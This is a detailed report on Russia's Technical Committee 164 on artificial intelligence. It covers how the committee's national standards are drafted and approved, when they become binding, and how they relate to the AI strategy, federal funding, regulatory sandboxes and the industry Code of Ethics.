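# Russia's Technical Committee 164 "Artificial Intelligence" in national AI policy and regulation

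## What TC 164 is and what legal force its standards have

Technical Committee for Standardization No. 164 "Artificial Intelligence" (TC 164) is where Russian companies, universities, research institutes and state agencies agree on national standards for artificial intelligence. These standards set out shared terms, requirements or test methods for makers, buyers and inspectors. Rosstandart, the federal agency for technical regulation and metrology, created the committee in 2019 and approves the standards it proposes. Each standard is either a GOST R, the ordinary Russian national standard, or a preliminary standard (PNST), which runs for a trial period of at most three years.

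Almost all of these documents are voluntary. Russia passed its first AI law, No. 243-FZ, in July 2026. For the seven years before that, companies had standards on how to build and test AI but no general AI statute. A 2015 law on standardization and a few exceptions to it determined how far anyone had to follow those standards.

### The committee

Rosstandart signed order No. 1732 on 25 July 2019, and the committee first met on 6 August. TC 164's slides for that meeting, *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019), list RVK, a state-owned venture capital company, as the original secretariat. They list Sergey Garbuk of the Higher School of Economics (HSE University) as the first chair and A. A. Lobunov of the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre best known for nuclear physics, as the first responsible secretary.

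On the same slides, the founders listed what they thought was missing. Users had little reason to trust AI systems because nobody guaranteed their quality, their reasoning was opaque, and an attacker could fool them with specially prepared inputs. There was no standard procedure for comparing one system with another or with a skilled human operator, and no standard format for data. The founders proposed to solve these problems mostly through measurement. They defined a trustworthy system as one that does its task above a set threshold (for example, no worse than a qualified human), creates no unacceptable threat to users, bystanders or the environment, and does both with a stated probability under all the conditions in which it may operate. That definition largely explains what the committee has produced since.

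TC 164 also represents Russia abroad. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together in a subcommittee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which their joint committee on information technology decided to create at a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017. TC 164 is the Russian "mirror" of SC 42 and acts as the permanent national body there, with a vote. Its first working groups closely followed SC 42's (foundational standards, big data, quality, applications), with one added for education. Russia has continued to participate in ISO. In August 2026, Rosstandart proposed to an ISO subcommittee a standard on the use of AI in metrology, the science of measurement, according to PRIME's *Росстандарт выступил с инициативой по ИИ в метрологии* (2026). Rosstandart's head, Anton Shalaev, said in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's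 *Росстандарт предложил создать международный стандарт ИИ-технологий в метрологии* (2026) that he expected to learn by the end of the year whether enough countries backed the proposal, and that he counted on support from the BRICS states.

The committee's big data working group started in September 2019 with 15 organisations. A year later it had 37 and became a subcommittee called "Data", as its head reported in *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы* (Hohlov, 2020). In March 2022 the committee closed its remaining working groups to comply with GOST R 1.1-2020 and kept subcommittees for health care, data and transport. At that meeting, according to *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting* (Institute of the Information Society, 2022), the representative of the company National Technologies asked for a procedure for handling membership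 applications and asked the committee to send members the voting records on draft standards. Members apparently did not receive those records routinely, almost three years after the committee was created.

Garbuk was still chairman in December 2025, when he was also acting director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific and technical information. Yuri Hohlov still headed the Data subcommittee, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference* (2025).

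The standardization law, No. 162-FZ of 29 June 2015, puts technical committees under Rosstandart. Under Article 11, as printed in Standartinform's *Федеральный закон о стандартизации в Российской Федерации* (2021, with amendments to December 2020), membership is voluntary and the different sides must be equally represented. But Rosstandart decides who the members are, appoints the chairman, and may dissolve a committee that submits no proposals to it for a year. A committee can approve only "technical specifications (reports)" by itself, a lesser category of document that parliament added in 2020 to speed up the adoption of new technology.

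### How a standard comes into force

GOST R 72514-2026, "Artificial Intelligence System Impact Assessment", illustrates the procedure well because its origin is clear. It guides organisations that develop, provide or use AI in assessing how a system may affect individuals and social groups. It covers when in the system's life to make the assessment and how to document it, and its appendices contain a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a sample template. The text began in SC 42. The international draft, ISO/IEC 42005, went to a ballot of national bodies in February 2024, and ISO and IEC published the final version in 2025. The Institute of the Information Society (IIS), a Russian research organisation and a member of TC 164, then translated it and prepared a Russian draft from the translation. TC 164 submitted the draft to Rosstandart, and the standard took effect on 1 May 2026, according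 to the IIS's *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published*.

A manufacturer, a seller or a government body can propose a standard, and the proposals often come from manufacturers, Shalaev said in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Глава Росстандарта Шалаев* (2026). He called it a myth that Rosstandart comes up with standards itself. Under Article 23 of the 2015 law, participants send Rosstandart their proposals for the national standardization programme. Trade associations also make proposals. The AI committee of RUSSOFT, an association of software developers, lists proposals for the 2023 plan and expert opinions on TC 164's drafts among its tasks, according to RUSSOFT's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*.

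Under Article 24, the developer of a draft standard notifies the technical committee, and Rosstandart posts the notice online within seven days. The notice must show where the draft differs from the corresponding international standard. Public comment then runs for at least 60 days. The developer must keep a list of all comments and how each was handled, revise the draft, and submit both to the committee, which has up to 90 days to review them. Shpunt's *Стандарты для ИИ в финальной стадии* reports that TC 164 had ten final drafts at this stage, seven on medical technology and three on basic terms. Members had until 11 May to finish reviewing the terminology drafts.

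The committee can recommend approval of a GOST R only by consensus. A simple majority can recommend rejection on a short list of grounds, such as a breach of procedure or a conflict with legislation, and a tie counts as rejection. A simple majority can also downgrade the draft to a preliminary standard, for instance to try out requirements for a new kind of product. A member who doubts that there was a consensus has seven days to complain to Rosstandart. Rosstandart makes the final decision within 30 days of receiving the committee's proposal and sets the date the standard takes effect.

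The procedure takes a little over six months if the comment period is the minimum allowed and the other main steps take the maximum. TC 164 planned for much longer. Hohlov scheduled a standard on specifications for big data projects to take a year from first draft to approval, and one on security and privacy in big data systems to take more than two years, from September 2020 to December 2022.

If a developer submits a draft as a preliminary standard from the start, only a simple majority of the committee is needed to recommend it. Before the three years run out, the committee must reach consensus on turning the document into a full GOST R. If it cannot, it proposes cancelling the document.

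TC 164 has to review drafts of Russia's national AI standards, but any participant in standardization may write them, so the common statement that TC 164 "drafts" the standards is only loosely true. The State Duma's *О стандартизации в Российской Федерации* (2015) originally defined a national standard as a document developed by a technical committee, but amendments in 2016 and 2020 changed the definition to allow other drafters. GOST R 72514 fits the newer wording, although its author and reviewer were connected through Hohlov, who chairs both the IIS board and the Data subcommittee. The law's safeguards against a draft being approved because of such ties are the public comment period and the consensus rule, which is one reason why access to voting records matters.

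### What the committee has produced

At the end of 2022 TC 164 had 63 member organisations. It had secured approval for 26 national standards and 14 preliminary ones, which together with earlier work gave Russia 68 AI standards, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*. A March 2024 presentation at Moscow State University put the committee's total at 76, with 43 GOST R and 33 preliminary standards. In June 2025 Shalaev spoke of about 150 standards in TASS's *Russia among world leaders in standardization of AI technologies*.

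The number of standards could have doubled in 15 months, but Shalaev was counting standards "in this area" and may have included documents from outside TC 164, so the last two figures can't be reliably compared. Either way, 150 AI standards would be less than 0.4% of the more than 41,500 GOSTs in force in Russia.

TC 164 mirrors SC 42, and many of its standards are adapted from international ones. The law encourages this, since Article 15 makes international standards the default basis for national ones unless they do not suit Russian conditions or Russia opposed them. One example is GOST R 72515-2026, a taxonomy for describing how transparent an AI system is, which came into force on the same day as GOST R 72514. Volgograd State University and IIS prepared it from ISO/IEC 12792:2025, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by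 Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026).

Of the 46 drafts that the federal budget paid for in 2022, however, the Institute of the Information Society classed only 7 as adaptations of international standards. Another 17 were original, and 22 were standards for measuring the quality of AI systems, each with test data sets. Much of this work is specific to one sector. By March 2024 there were 11 standards for clinical medicine, 10 for education, 8 for transport and 7 for satellite and aerial imaging of the Earth.

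Shalaev presents this as a national choice. He told TASS that other countries standardised the technologies themselves, while Russia chose to focus on testing and evaluation in particular uses. That seems right as a description of emphasis, and the same approach appears in the 2019 slides, which compared the machine with a human operator. But it leaves out impact assessment and transparency, which are matters of management and disclosure. He also claims that Russia is among the world leaders in AI standardisation, but he bases this on the number of documents, which doesn't measure how many developers use them.

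The committee has also tried to take the testing approach abroad. In 2023 it signed a memorandum with RUSSOFT and an Indian–Russian technology chamber, and the partners have since published white papers on assessing AI in health care and agriculture. HSE University said the goal was to produce common Russian and Indian documents on how to test such systems, and then promote them to ISO and IEC.

Russia has continued to issue original AI standards in 2026. Rosstandart approved its first GOST for toys that use AI, effective 1 September. It covers products for children aged 1 to 14, such as dolls that recognise speech, but not general-purpose software. It has no international counterpart, according to St Petersburg Polytechnic University's *Росстандарт утвердил первый ГОСТ для игрушек с технологиями ИИ*. Industry writes some of the standards. The Big Data Association, whose members include Yandex,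 VK and Sber, began work in early 2025 on a preliminary standard for synthetic data, artificial records that reproduce the patterns of real ones without information about actual people. The association says developers cannot train "sovereign" Russian models without synthetic data, according to Telyashev's *В России создали национальный стандарт для синтетических данных* (2026).

### Why a GOST R is voluntary, and when it binds

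Under Law 162-FZ, standards are voluntary by default. Article 4 lists voluntary application first among the principles of standardization, and Article 26 repeats the rule for all documents of the national system unless legislation provides otherwise. A company that deploys an AI system without any impact assessment therefore breaks no rule by ignoring GOST R 72514. Approval by a federal agency does not make a standard mandatory. A standard can become binding in four ways, which differ considerably in whom they bind.

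Under Article 26(3) of the law, a national standard becomes mandatory for a manufacturer or service provider that publicly declares its product to comply. Printing the standard's number on the label or in the user manual counts as a declaration, and so does using the mark of the national standardization system. This gives buyers some protection against empty claims, but a company with doubts about its product can avoid the obligation by not declaring compliance. The rule has the most effect when a standard contains a test that a product can fail, as TC 164's quality standards do. It has much less effect when a standard offers guidance on how to carry out an assessment.

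Article 27 allows a legal act to refer to a standard if the body issuing the act has the power to set the requirement in question. The reference must name the standard, its dates of approval and entry into force, and the relevant clauses, and the drafters must attach the full text to the draft act. Once a standard is on the list of those with such references, Rosstandart must give the government and the agencies concerned a year's notice before amending or cancelling it. Depending on its wording, the act may require compliance with the standard or merely accept compliance as one way to meet a requirement. This is how a TC 164 document could become a rule for a whole industry. However, Article 27 mentions only national standards and technical reference books, not preliminary standards, which made up over 40% of the committee's stock in March 2024.

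Parties can make a standard binding on each other by writing it into a contract. If a hospital and a software company agree that a diagnostic system must pass the tests in a particular GOST R, the hospital can enforce the clause, but a competitor or a patient who is not a party to the contract generally cannot.

Public procurement works through the same mechanism on a larger scale. Article 3 of Law 162-FZ lists the use of standards in state and municipal purchasing among the tasks of standardization. Article 33 of the procurement law, No. 44-FZ, adds some pressure by requiring public buyers to describe what they want in the terms of national standards or justify using other terms. Suppliers that do not bid can still ignore the standard, but staying out of public procurement may not be practical for a developer whose main customers are public hospitals, schools or ministries.

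Some standards are mandatory without any of these steps. Article 4 exempts the fields listed in Article 6 from the principle that standards are voluntary. These fields are defence products under state orders, products that protect or involve state secrets and other restricted information, and nuclear safety. The government sets a separate procedure for standards in these fields. Defence is relevant to TC 164, as the slides from its first meeting listed the state armaments programme among the programmes it would work with.

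The other exception covers standards for organising road traffic that are on a special government list. In October 2026 a Parlamentskaya Gazeta interviewer told Shalaev that members of the St Petersburg legislature wanted one such standard, a GOST on separating pedestrians from turning cars, made advisory because it had lengthened waits at junctions and led to more accidents (*Антон Шалаев*, 2026). TC 164 has a subcommittee on AI in road transport, but its standards would bind road authorities under this exception only if the government added them to the list.

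## How the national strategy and federal funding set the committee's work

President Vladimir Putin approved the National AI Strategy by Decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019, eleven weeks after TC 164 was created. The committee had already met by then. In the decree, Putin also ordered a federal project for AI and told the government to set aside money for the strategy in every budget from 2020 to 2030. A framework for regulating AI followed in 2020, and then a programme of standards to be written between 2021 and 2024.

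### Standards in the 2019 strategy

The strategy attached to Decree No. 490 covers standards mainly in two paragraphs. Paragraph 34, on software, calls for Russia to develop common standards for safety (including fault tolerance) and compatibility, along with reference architectures, criteria for comparing programs, and open test environments for measuring quality. One of the seven items in paragraph 49, on regulation, is to create unified systems of standardization and conformity assessment for AI products, cooperate with other countries on standards, and make certification possible.

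The passage is about making certification possible, which is much weaker than requiring it. Compulsory testing would have fit poorly with the document's preceding paragraph, which warns that too much regulation could considerably slow the development and adoption of AI.

Paragraph 38 is also relevant to the committee's work, although it does not contain the word "standard". It provides for uniform methods of describing, collecting and labelling data, and a mechanism for checking compliance. TC 164's big data group, which started a month before Putin signed the decree, was already working in this area.

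The committee's founders had called for much of this in August 2019. The government was already making AI policy that summer, when it signed an agreement with Sberbank, the largest state bank, on developing the technology (Gokhberg, Turovets, Vishnevsky et al., *Искусственный интеллект в России*, 2025). The founders may have influenced the strategy, or they and its drafters may have drawn on the same discussions. Either way, the committee did not get its focus on testing from the strategy.

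The strategy names neither TC 164 nor Rosstandart, and it sets no target for the number of standards. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), describes the strategy's goals for 2024 and 2030 as qualitative. Paragraph 56 required the government to turn these goals into measurable indicators and lists the parts of the strategy to take them from. These include the passages on scientific publications, microprocessors and the number of organisations using AI, but not the two paragraphs on standards, so the government could report progress on the strategy without counting standards.

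### The 2020 framework

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the framework for regulating AI and robotics, order No. 2129-r, on 19 August 2020. The framework gave standards a more prominent place than the strategy had. It made forming a national system of standardization and conformity assessment one of three tasks for regulation. The other two were to lay the legal foundations for new uses of AI, mainly by encouraging them, and to find the legal barriers that held developers back.

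The order's approach to risk also favoured voluntary standards. It accepted restrictive rules only where AI carried an objectively high risk of harm, and the use of AI was not in itself a reason for restrictions. The state was to support rules that market participants wrote and enforced themselves, and the order lists national standards and ethics codes as examples. This is probably the clearest official statement that standards could serve some of the functions of law.

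The framework's terms have the meanings given in the strategy "and also in national standards", which means TC 164's terminology documents can be used to interpret a government order. But the order does not name any particular standard, so it does not make any of them binding.

Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, write that the framework envisaged a combination of statutory, ethical and technical regulation, with TC 164 as the technical part. All three work for Sberbank, which has an interest in light regulation, and their account is favourable. They estimate that the state had carried out more than half of the framework's provisions by late 2024. Their examples are mostly laws and government decisions on sandboxes, driverless vehicles, medical software and data, so the estimate provides little evidence of progress on the standardization task.

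The framework expired on 31 December 2024. An association of AI companies has drafted a successor that would run to 2030, and officials have discussed it in the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament) and the Ministry of Digital Development. The government does not appear to have adopted it. Law 243-FZ has since given Russia binding rules on large foundation models, but it does not replace a plan for how statutes, standards and ethics codes should fit together.

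### The programme of 131 standards

The strategy and the framework did not specify which standards TC 164 should work on. The Ministry of Economic Development and Rosstandart did so in a joint programme of priority standards for 2021–2024. The amended version they approved on 29 December 2023 contained 131 standards, according to Neznamov and colleagues.

The programme had 14 headings. Five were general and covered standards common to several sectors, data, information infrastructure, quality, and ways of using AI. The other nine covered road transport, water transport, education, health, industry, construction, measuring instruments, specialized equipment, and spatial data with remote sensing of the Earth. The committee's output matches this list fairly well, since the sectors where it had the most standards by March 2024 all have a heading.

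It is much less clear how many of the 131 the committee finished, and Neznamov and colleagues give no count. In the 15 months to March 2024 the committee's total grew by about two and a half standards a month, to 76. Even if all 76 belonged to the programme, Rosstandart would have had to approve nearly six a month for the rest of 2024 to reach 131, more than double the earlier pace, so some of the work probably continued past the end of 2024. Shalaev's count from June 2025 is broader and doesn't show how many of the 131 were finished.

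The programme also seems to have no successor. Neznamov and colleagues, writing after it ended, do not mention one. TC 164 can still propose work through the general national standardization programme, but it seems to no longer have a multi-year list of AI standards backed by an economic ministry.

The strategy's item on standards also covers conformity assessment, where the state has done roughly what it promised but no more. Rosstandart registered Intellimetrics, the first Russian certification system for AI that covers more than one sector. Certification is voluntary and is meant to test AI against TC 164's national standards and confirm that an algorithm performs as claimed in a given setting.

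### Who paid for the drafts

Putin set a deadline of 15 December 2019 for the federal project "Artificial Intelligence". The project's official passport, which sets out its managers, targets and tasks, dates from 27 August 2020. The project ran from the start of 2021 to the end of 2024 as one of nine in the Digital Economy programme. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko oversaw it, and Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister of economic development, managed it. The Ministry of Economic Development therefore both ran the project and approved the list of standards.

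None of the project's six indicators of success was about standards. They included the number of papers at leading conferences (from 33 in 2019 to 90 in 2024), AI specialists trained each year (from 650 to 4,241) and companies that received support (1,199 by 2024). Under the project, another body, the Academy of Cryptography, was to carry out 16 studies over the four years and develop information security requirements for AI, with a view to its use in state information systems.

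The largest known payment for standards went to HSE University. Russian Search News, citing the Russian outlet Rusbase, reported a budget of over 100 million rubles for more than 70 standards. That is about 1.4 million rubles per standard. The first were due by the end of 2021 and the final versions by the end of October 2022. The subjects included communication networks, video analytics, archives, the property market and the control of alcohol sales.

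The amount is second-hand, and the news item does not give the budget line. The money most likely came from the federal project, since the dates fit the project's first two years and its ministry had commissioned the list. The Institute of the Information Society also counted 46 drafts paid for from the federal budget in 2022, which shows that public money was funding this work on a large scale. But none of this proves that the project funded HSE's contract.

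By the end of 2022 the committee had only 40 approved standards in total, well short of the 70 that HSE was to complete by October. HSE may still have met its deadline, because a finished draft can wait months for the committee's review and Rosstandart's approval. The arrangement also raises a question about the review's independence, because the committee's chairman, Garbuk, had come from the staff of the university that was writing the drafts. The consensus rule, however, limits what a chairman can push through.

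HSE wrote the first national AI standard for agriculture with Cognitive Pilot, a developer of driverless vehicles, the company's Yuri Minkin told Shpunt. Involving a developer makes the standard more likely to be used, but it also lets a company help define the tests for its own kind of product.

Commissioning dozens of standards at once also created a risk that the technology would outpace them. Vladimir Krylov, a scientific consultant at the software company Artezio, told Shpunt that many of the committee's ten final drafts on terminology and medicine already seemed out of date. He said they assumed a model that learns one task from labelled examples, whereas developers now adapt models pre-trained on huge amounts of general data. Roman Titov of CrossTech Solutions Group was less worried, because many new algorithms still fit the existing standards and only fundamentally new ones would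 require additions. Krylov's argument is more convincing for standards that prescribe how to train or test a model. Standards that only cover whether a system diagnoses as well as a doctor can more easily remain useful when methods change.

The Digital Economy programme ended in December 2024. The government replaced it with the Data Economy national project, which runs to 2030, and extended the federal AI project within it. Neznamov and colleagues do not mention funding for standards in the extended project. Industry has written some of the newer drafts, but that is not enough to show that it has taken over funding the work.

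### The 2024 revision of the strategy

The strategy was due for revision every three years under its own terms, but Putin revised it after more than four, by Decree No. 124 of 15 February 2024. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Russian companies had built their own large language models. The revision added a section on introducing trustworthy AI technologies and ten definitions, including those of large foundation models, large generative models and trustworthy AI.

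Neznamov and colleagues count 28 areas of regulation in the revised text and 9 in the original. The 2019 paragraph on regulation has only seven lettered items, so they must have counted some parts separately, but the list clearly grew a great deal. Most of the growth they describe concerns developers' access to data, including anonymized personal and health data. Another new aim is to remove unjustified restrictions on large generative models and settle how far developers are responsible for them.

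Neznamov and colleagues list no new task for technical standards in the revised strategy. The closest is the section on trustworthy AI, a term that TC 164's founders had already defined at their first meeting. The strategy's new definition therefore gives the committee a reason to claim a role, though the revisers seem to have focused on other matters. The revisers also made the use of AI a condition for receiving certain subsidies. They could have given companies a financial reason to follow standards by making compliance a condition too, but Neznamov and colleagues report no such requirement.

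### Who steers AI policy in 2026

The 2019 strategy left coordination to the government's commission on digital development. On 26 February 2026 Putin created a separate presidential commission on AI to make state policy on developing and adopting the technology more effective, according to Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026). Its first co-chairs were Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the Presidential Administration, and Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister and the government's chief of staff.

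On 6 March Mishustin approved the members of a government subcommission on AI, also under Grigorenko. The law firm KKMP, in *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation*, describes the resulting structure as a three-tier system that extends to the regions. The Moskva news agency reports in *Комиссии по ИИ созданы в 89 регионах России* that all 89 regions Russia counts as its own, including occupied Ukrainian territory, now have AI commissions under their governors.

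Grigorenko left the government in October and became a deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board. On 26 November Putin made Chernyshenko co-chair of the AI commission in his place, as Kommersant reported in *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026). Chernyshenko also took over the government subcommission and the presidium of the digital development commission, according to Life.ru's *Путин изменил состав комиссии по ИИ* (2026). These appointments put Chernyshenko, who oversaw the federal AI project when it began, back in charge of much of AI policy.

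Standards do not seem to be high on the presidential commission's agenda. According to Kommersant, the commission's tasks include coordinating state bodies, the central bank and other organisations in developing and adopting AI, and its members include Sber and Yandex. Photographs in the Kremlin's account of the July meeting show the ministers of finance, digital development and industry, and the heads of Sberbank and the online retailer Wildberries. The industry minister may be able to raise the subject of standards there, because Rosstandart answers to his ministry.

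In his September instructions on AI, Putin instead told the government to give scientists access to Russian models by 1 March 2027 and to collect scientific and technical information centrally for training them, according to Profile's *Путин поручил обеспечить сбор данных для обучения российских ИИ-моделей* (2026). On 30 September, the State Duma set up a committee on digital development and AI, led by Alexander Sidyakin, that will deal with regulation, as Kashevarova (2026) reported in *В Госдуме IX созыва создали комитет по ИИ и цифровому развитию*.

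At a lower level, Rosstandart and the state Institute of Standardization guide and monitor TC 164's work, according to Moscow State University's 2024 slides. The government may soon have another chance to give the committee a larger task, since Chernyshenko said in November 2026 that it would shortly update the national strategy again. He named an economic effect of 11.2 trillion rubles as the key indicator for the strategy, according to the Moskva agency.

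## How standards relate to regulatory sandboxes and the Code of Ethics

The 2020 framework listed national standards and ethics codes together, as rules that industry could write for itself. Less than three weeks earlier, Russia had passed a law on regulatory sandboxes, which it calls experimental legal regimes. There are very few formal links between these tools, though in principle they could work together. A company would try out a new system in a sandbox, TC 164 would turn the test methods that worked into a standard, and the Code of Ethics would commit companies to using it.

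### How an experimental legal regime works

A regime lets named participants temporarily follow special rules in place of certain existing ones. Law No. 258-FZ of 31 July 2020 covers medicine, transport, farming, finance, distance selling, construction, public services and industry, and the government can add others. The procedure below follows the July 2021 version of the law.

A company, individual entrepreneur or state body applies to the Ministry of Economic Development with a draft programme. The applicant must show that existing rules make the innovation impossible or much harder, and assess the risks to people, property and state security. Foreign companies cannot apply.

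The ministry takes up to 15 working days to check the application. It then consults the agency that regulates the field, a business association and, if the regime would cover only one region, that region's government. They have 25 working days to respond, and the ministry has another 15 to form its own view. If the ministry, the regulator and the region all object, the application fails. If they all agree, it goes to the government, and if they disagree, a coordinating body tries to settle the matter. This last stage takes up to 30 working days, so a straightforward application should take about four months at most. The government then approves the regime and its programme together. In finance the Bank of Russia decides instead, but it had not used this power by late 2025, according to Kovalenko's *Experimental Legal Regime* (2025).

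The programme lists the provisions that participants may ignore and the ones they must follow instead. It can override a federal law only if that law expressly allows it, so in July 2021 parliament passed a companion law, No. 331-FZ, to add such permissions to other statutes. *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) explains that in health care, for example, the usual requirements for an ethics committee and an expert council do not apply when participants use AI under a regime. Participants may also process anonymised personal data without consent, but they cannot pass the data on and must destroy it when they leave the regime.

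GOST R standards are voluntary, so companies don't need a sandbox to be exempt from them. A standard could still be useful as one of the replacement rules. Because the programme is a legal act, the government could use it to exempt participants from an outdated requirement on condition that they pass the tests in a particular GOST R. This would be a sensible use of TC 164's work, but the law does not require a programme to include standards. Buryaga and colleagues discuss both GOST R 70250-2022, on AI in road vehicles, and the regimes for driverless vehicles, but they do not report that any of the regimes requires the standard.

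Participants must tell customers how the special rules differ from the ordinary ones, and a customer who then goes ahead is treated as having consented. Participants must also notify bystanders, for example with signs at the entrance to the area, but do not need their consent. The ministry can expel a participant that violates the programme more than twice in a calendar year or commits more than one gross breach.

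Under the 2021 version, a regime could last three years. Participants report their results at least 70 working days before it ends. The ministry then holds a public discussion and decides with the regulator and the business association whether the special rules should become general. If they recommend this, the government either starts to amend the general rules or extends the regime by a year.

Rosstandart and the technical committees have no assigned role in this review. A participant can propose a standard based on what it learned, as anyone can, but the law sets out no procedure for passing the results of a finished trial to TC 164. Participants may worry more about their businesses. Shakhov (2025), in *Введение экспериментальных правовых режимов в условиях цифровой трансформации*, points out that they invest without a guarantee that the special rules will continue, and he proposes insuring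 those investments.

### Insurance, harm and the 2026 expansion

The original law allowed a programme to require liability insurance. Law No. 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 made insurance provisions compulsory in every programme. They must cover harm to other people's life, health or property, including harm caused by AI. The law took effect on 5 January 2025 and also requires the government to send parliament an annual report on the regimes, according to a legal notice from Odessky district, *Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима*. The bill also dropped the rule that applicants must have no criminal record, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*.

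The 2024 law also provides for a commission to examine cases in which AI causes harm under a regime. The commission looks at how serious the harm was, its possible causes and how to prevent a repeat. Neznamov and colleagues describe this as a way to identify who is responsible. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024), in *Страхование гражданской ответственности за причинение вреда при внедрении искусственного интеллекта*, object that the law leaves unclear who is liable when several specialists have worked on a system at different stages.

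Both descriptions can be right, since a commission can establish the facts of an accident even if the law hasn't settled in advance who pays. But that uncertainty complicates insurance. Under the Civil Code, a liability policy can only cover the person who bears the liability, so a participant may not know whether to insure itself or the developer. Battakhov and Ovchinnikova also want parliament to define the insured events and sums by law, because each programme currently sets its own. TC 164's standards could help, since an insurer or a commission could ask whether the system had passed a recognised test. Neither Neznamov and colleagues nor Battakhov and Ovchinnikova mention a requirement to pass such a test.

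In June 2026 parliament widened the regimes. Until then, an applicant had to point to an existing rule that stood in the way. The government can now set up a regime in a field that has no general regulation, including for AI (RAPSI, *Эксперименты с цифровыми инновациями разрешат без правового барьера*, 2026). The maximum term also rose from three years to five (Sostav, *Госдума приняла закон, упрощающий запуск экспериментов с ИИ*, 2026). A regime can therefore supply the first rules for a new technology, which people had mostly expected standards to do.

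AI agents may be an early case in which companies face both sandbox rules and a standard on the same subject, written by different people. In November 2026 the Ministry of Economic Development proposed using a sandbox regime to set rules for deals that AI agents make, according to Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами* (2026). Sberbank has separately drafted a standard on AI agents.

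### How many regimes there are

Buryaga and colleagues counted 16 regimes under way in 2025, 13 of them for unmanned vehicles. In one, Yandex tests cars with a safety driver in Moscow, Innopolis and Sirius, and cars with nobody inside in Skolkovo and Innopolis, where a human operator supervises remotely. Another covers driverless trucks on the M-11 motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg and on two other motorways. Its participants include the truck maker KAMAZ and the retailers Magnit and X5. Most of the regimes that don't involve vehicles are in health care.

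The number has since grown slightly. Kovalenko cites a Ministry of Economic Development forecast of 18 regimes introduced so far, and she found three running in telemedicine in November 2025. In September 2026 the government and the authorities of Sirius, a federal territory on the Black Sea, were due to consider another regime for Russian technology, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В «Сириусе» могут запустить эксперимент для развития российских технологий ИИ* (2026).

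Eighteen regimes in about five years is not many, and each covers only the participants named in it or admitted later. This is one reason they could not replace standards, which any developer can use. It is also hard to judge how well the regimes have worked because, according to Kovalenko, there was no complete information on their progress or results as of November 2025. The annual reports should help, and a Federation Council committee reviewed one in July 2026.

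### Medicine, where the tools come closest

Moscow has had its own sandbox since 1 July 2020, under a separate law, No. 123-FZ of 24 April 2020, which predates the national one. Parliament created the Moscow regime directly, for one city and for AI in particular, whereas under Law 258-FZ the government approves a new programme for each regime. The main attraction of the Moscow sandbox is that participants get access to anonymised data sets for developing AI. Neznamov and colleagues add that products with a proven benefit are to become mandatory in Moscow and then spread elsewhere. If that happens, a product could go from a city sandbox to compulsory use without a national standard at any stage.

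The Centre for Diagnostics and Telemedicine, part of the Moscow Health Department, runs the city's best-known medical AI project, a trial of computer vision on medical images. The trial did not start under the Moscow AI law or the national sandbox law. The Moscow government ordered it by its own decree, No. 1543-PP of 21 November 2019, five months before parliament passed the Moscow law and eight months before the national one.

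The centre also writes standards. The Institute of the Information Society names it among the developers of the standards that TC 164 had got approved by the end of 2022. The centre has tested many products on real scans, so it is well placed to define a fair test, and its drafts probably reflect some of that experience. This is an inference from the centre's involvement in both activities, and it does not show that any particular threshold or procedure in a GOST R came from the trial.

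The early drafts may not have taken much from comparisons with doctors. Vladimir Krylov, the Artezio consultant, complained to Shpunt that the committee's seven medical drafts lacked a method for comparing an AI system with a human. In cancer diagnosis, he said, an average doctor might be right about 75% of the time and a top clinic 97%, so whether a hospital should adopt a system that is right 85% of the time depends on which doctors it would replace or assist. TC 164's founders had defined trustworthy AI partly by comparison with a qualified human, so if Krylov was right, the drafts left out a central part of the committee's plan.

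By law, software that counts as a medical device, including AI software, needs state registration from the health care regulator, Roszdravnadzor. The regulator has up to 50 working days to complete the procedure, not counting clinical tests. The government adopted special registration rules for AI in November 2020. Neznamov and colleagues mention 12 national standards for AI in clinical medicine alongside these rules, but do not say that developers must meet the standards to register their software. Developers can presumably use the standards to plan tests and organise evidence.

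A newer standard, GOST R 72484-2025, may help developers work out whether their product is a medical device. According to www1.ru, it separates medical devices with AI, which diagnose disease, monitor patients or analyse examinations, from AI-based services such as chatbots and reporting tools. The first group closely resembles the software that needs registration. However, the health care law contains the legal definition of a medical device, so a developer cannot avoid registration by citing a voluntary standard.

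The Moscow Health Department also takes part in one of the national regimes. Since October 2025 it has had the key role in a trial that lets patients consent to treatment with an electronic handwritten signature, and it selects the participating clinics, as Kovalenko describes. The department is thus involved in a federal sandbox, a trial of its own and, through its centre, the drafting of national standards.

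### The Code of Ethics

The AI Alliance, an association of large Russian technology companies, drew up the Code of Ethics in 2021. The government's Analytical Center, the Ministry of Economic Development and academics supported the work, according to Neznamov and colleagues. Organisations join voluntarily and commit to the code's principles. By April 2025, 335 businesses, 21 federal and regional agencies and 50 international participants had joined, according to Buryaga and colleagues.

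Their summary groups the commitments under six principles. Human rights come first. Signatories should not discriminate, and should assess the risk to people's rights before they introduce a system. They should manage risks responsibly, protect information and make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. Humans remain responsible for what AI does, and signatories should not leave moral choices to it. The other principles cover using AI for the public benefit, competing fairly while cooperating on safety and quality, and giving truthful information about a system's abilities and risks. One provision also calls for developers to identify in good time any AI that has become a "strong" system.

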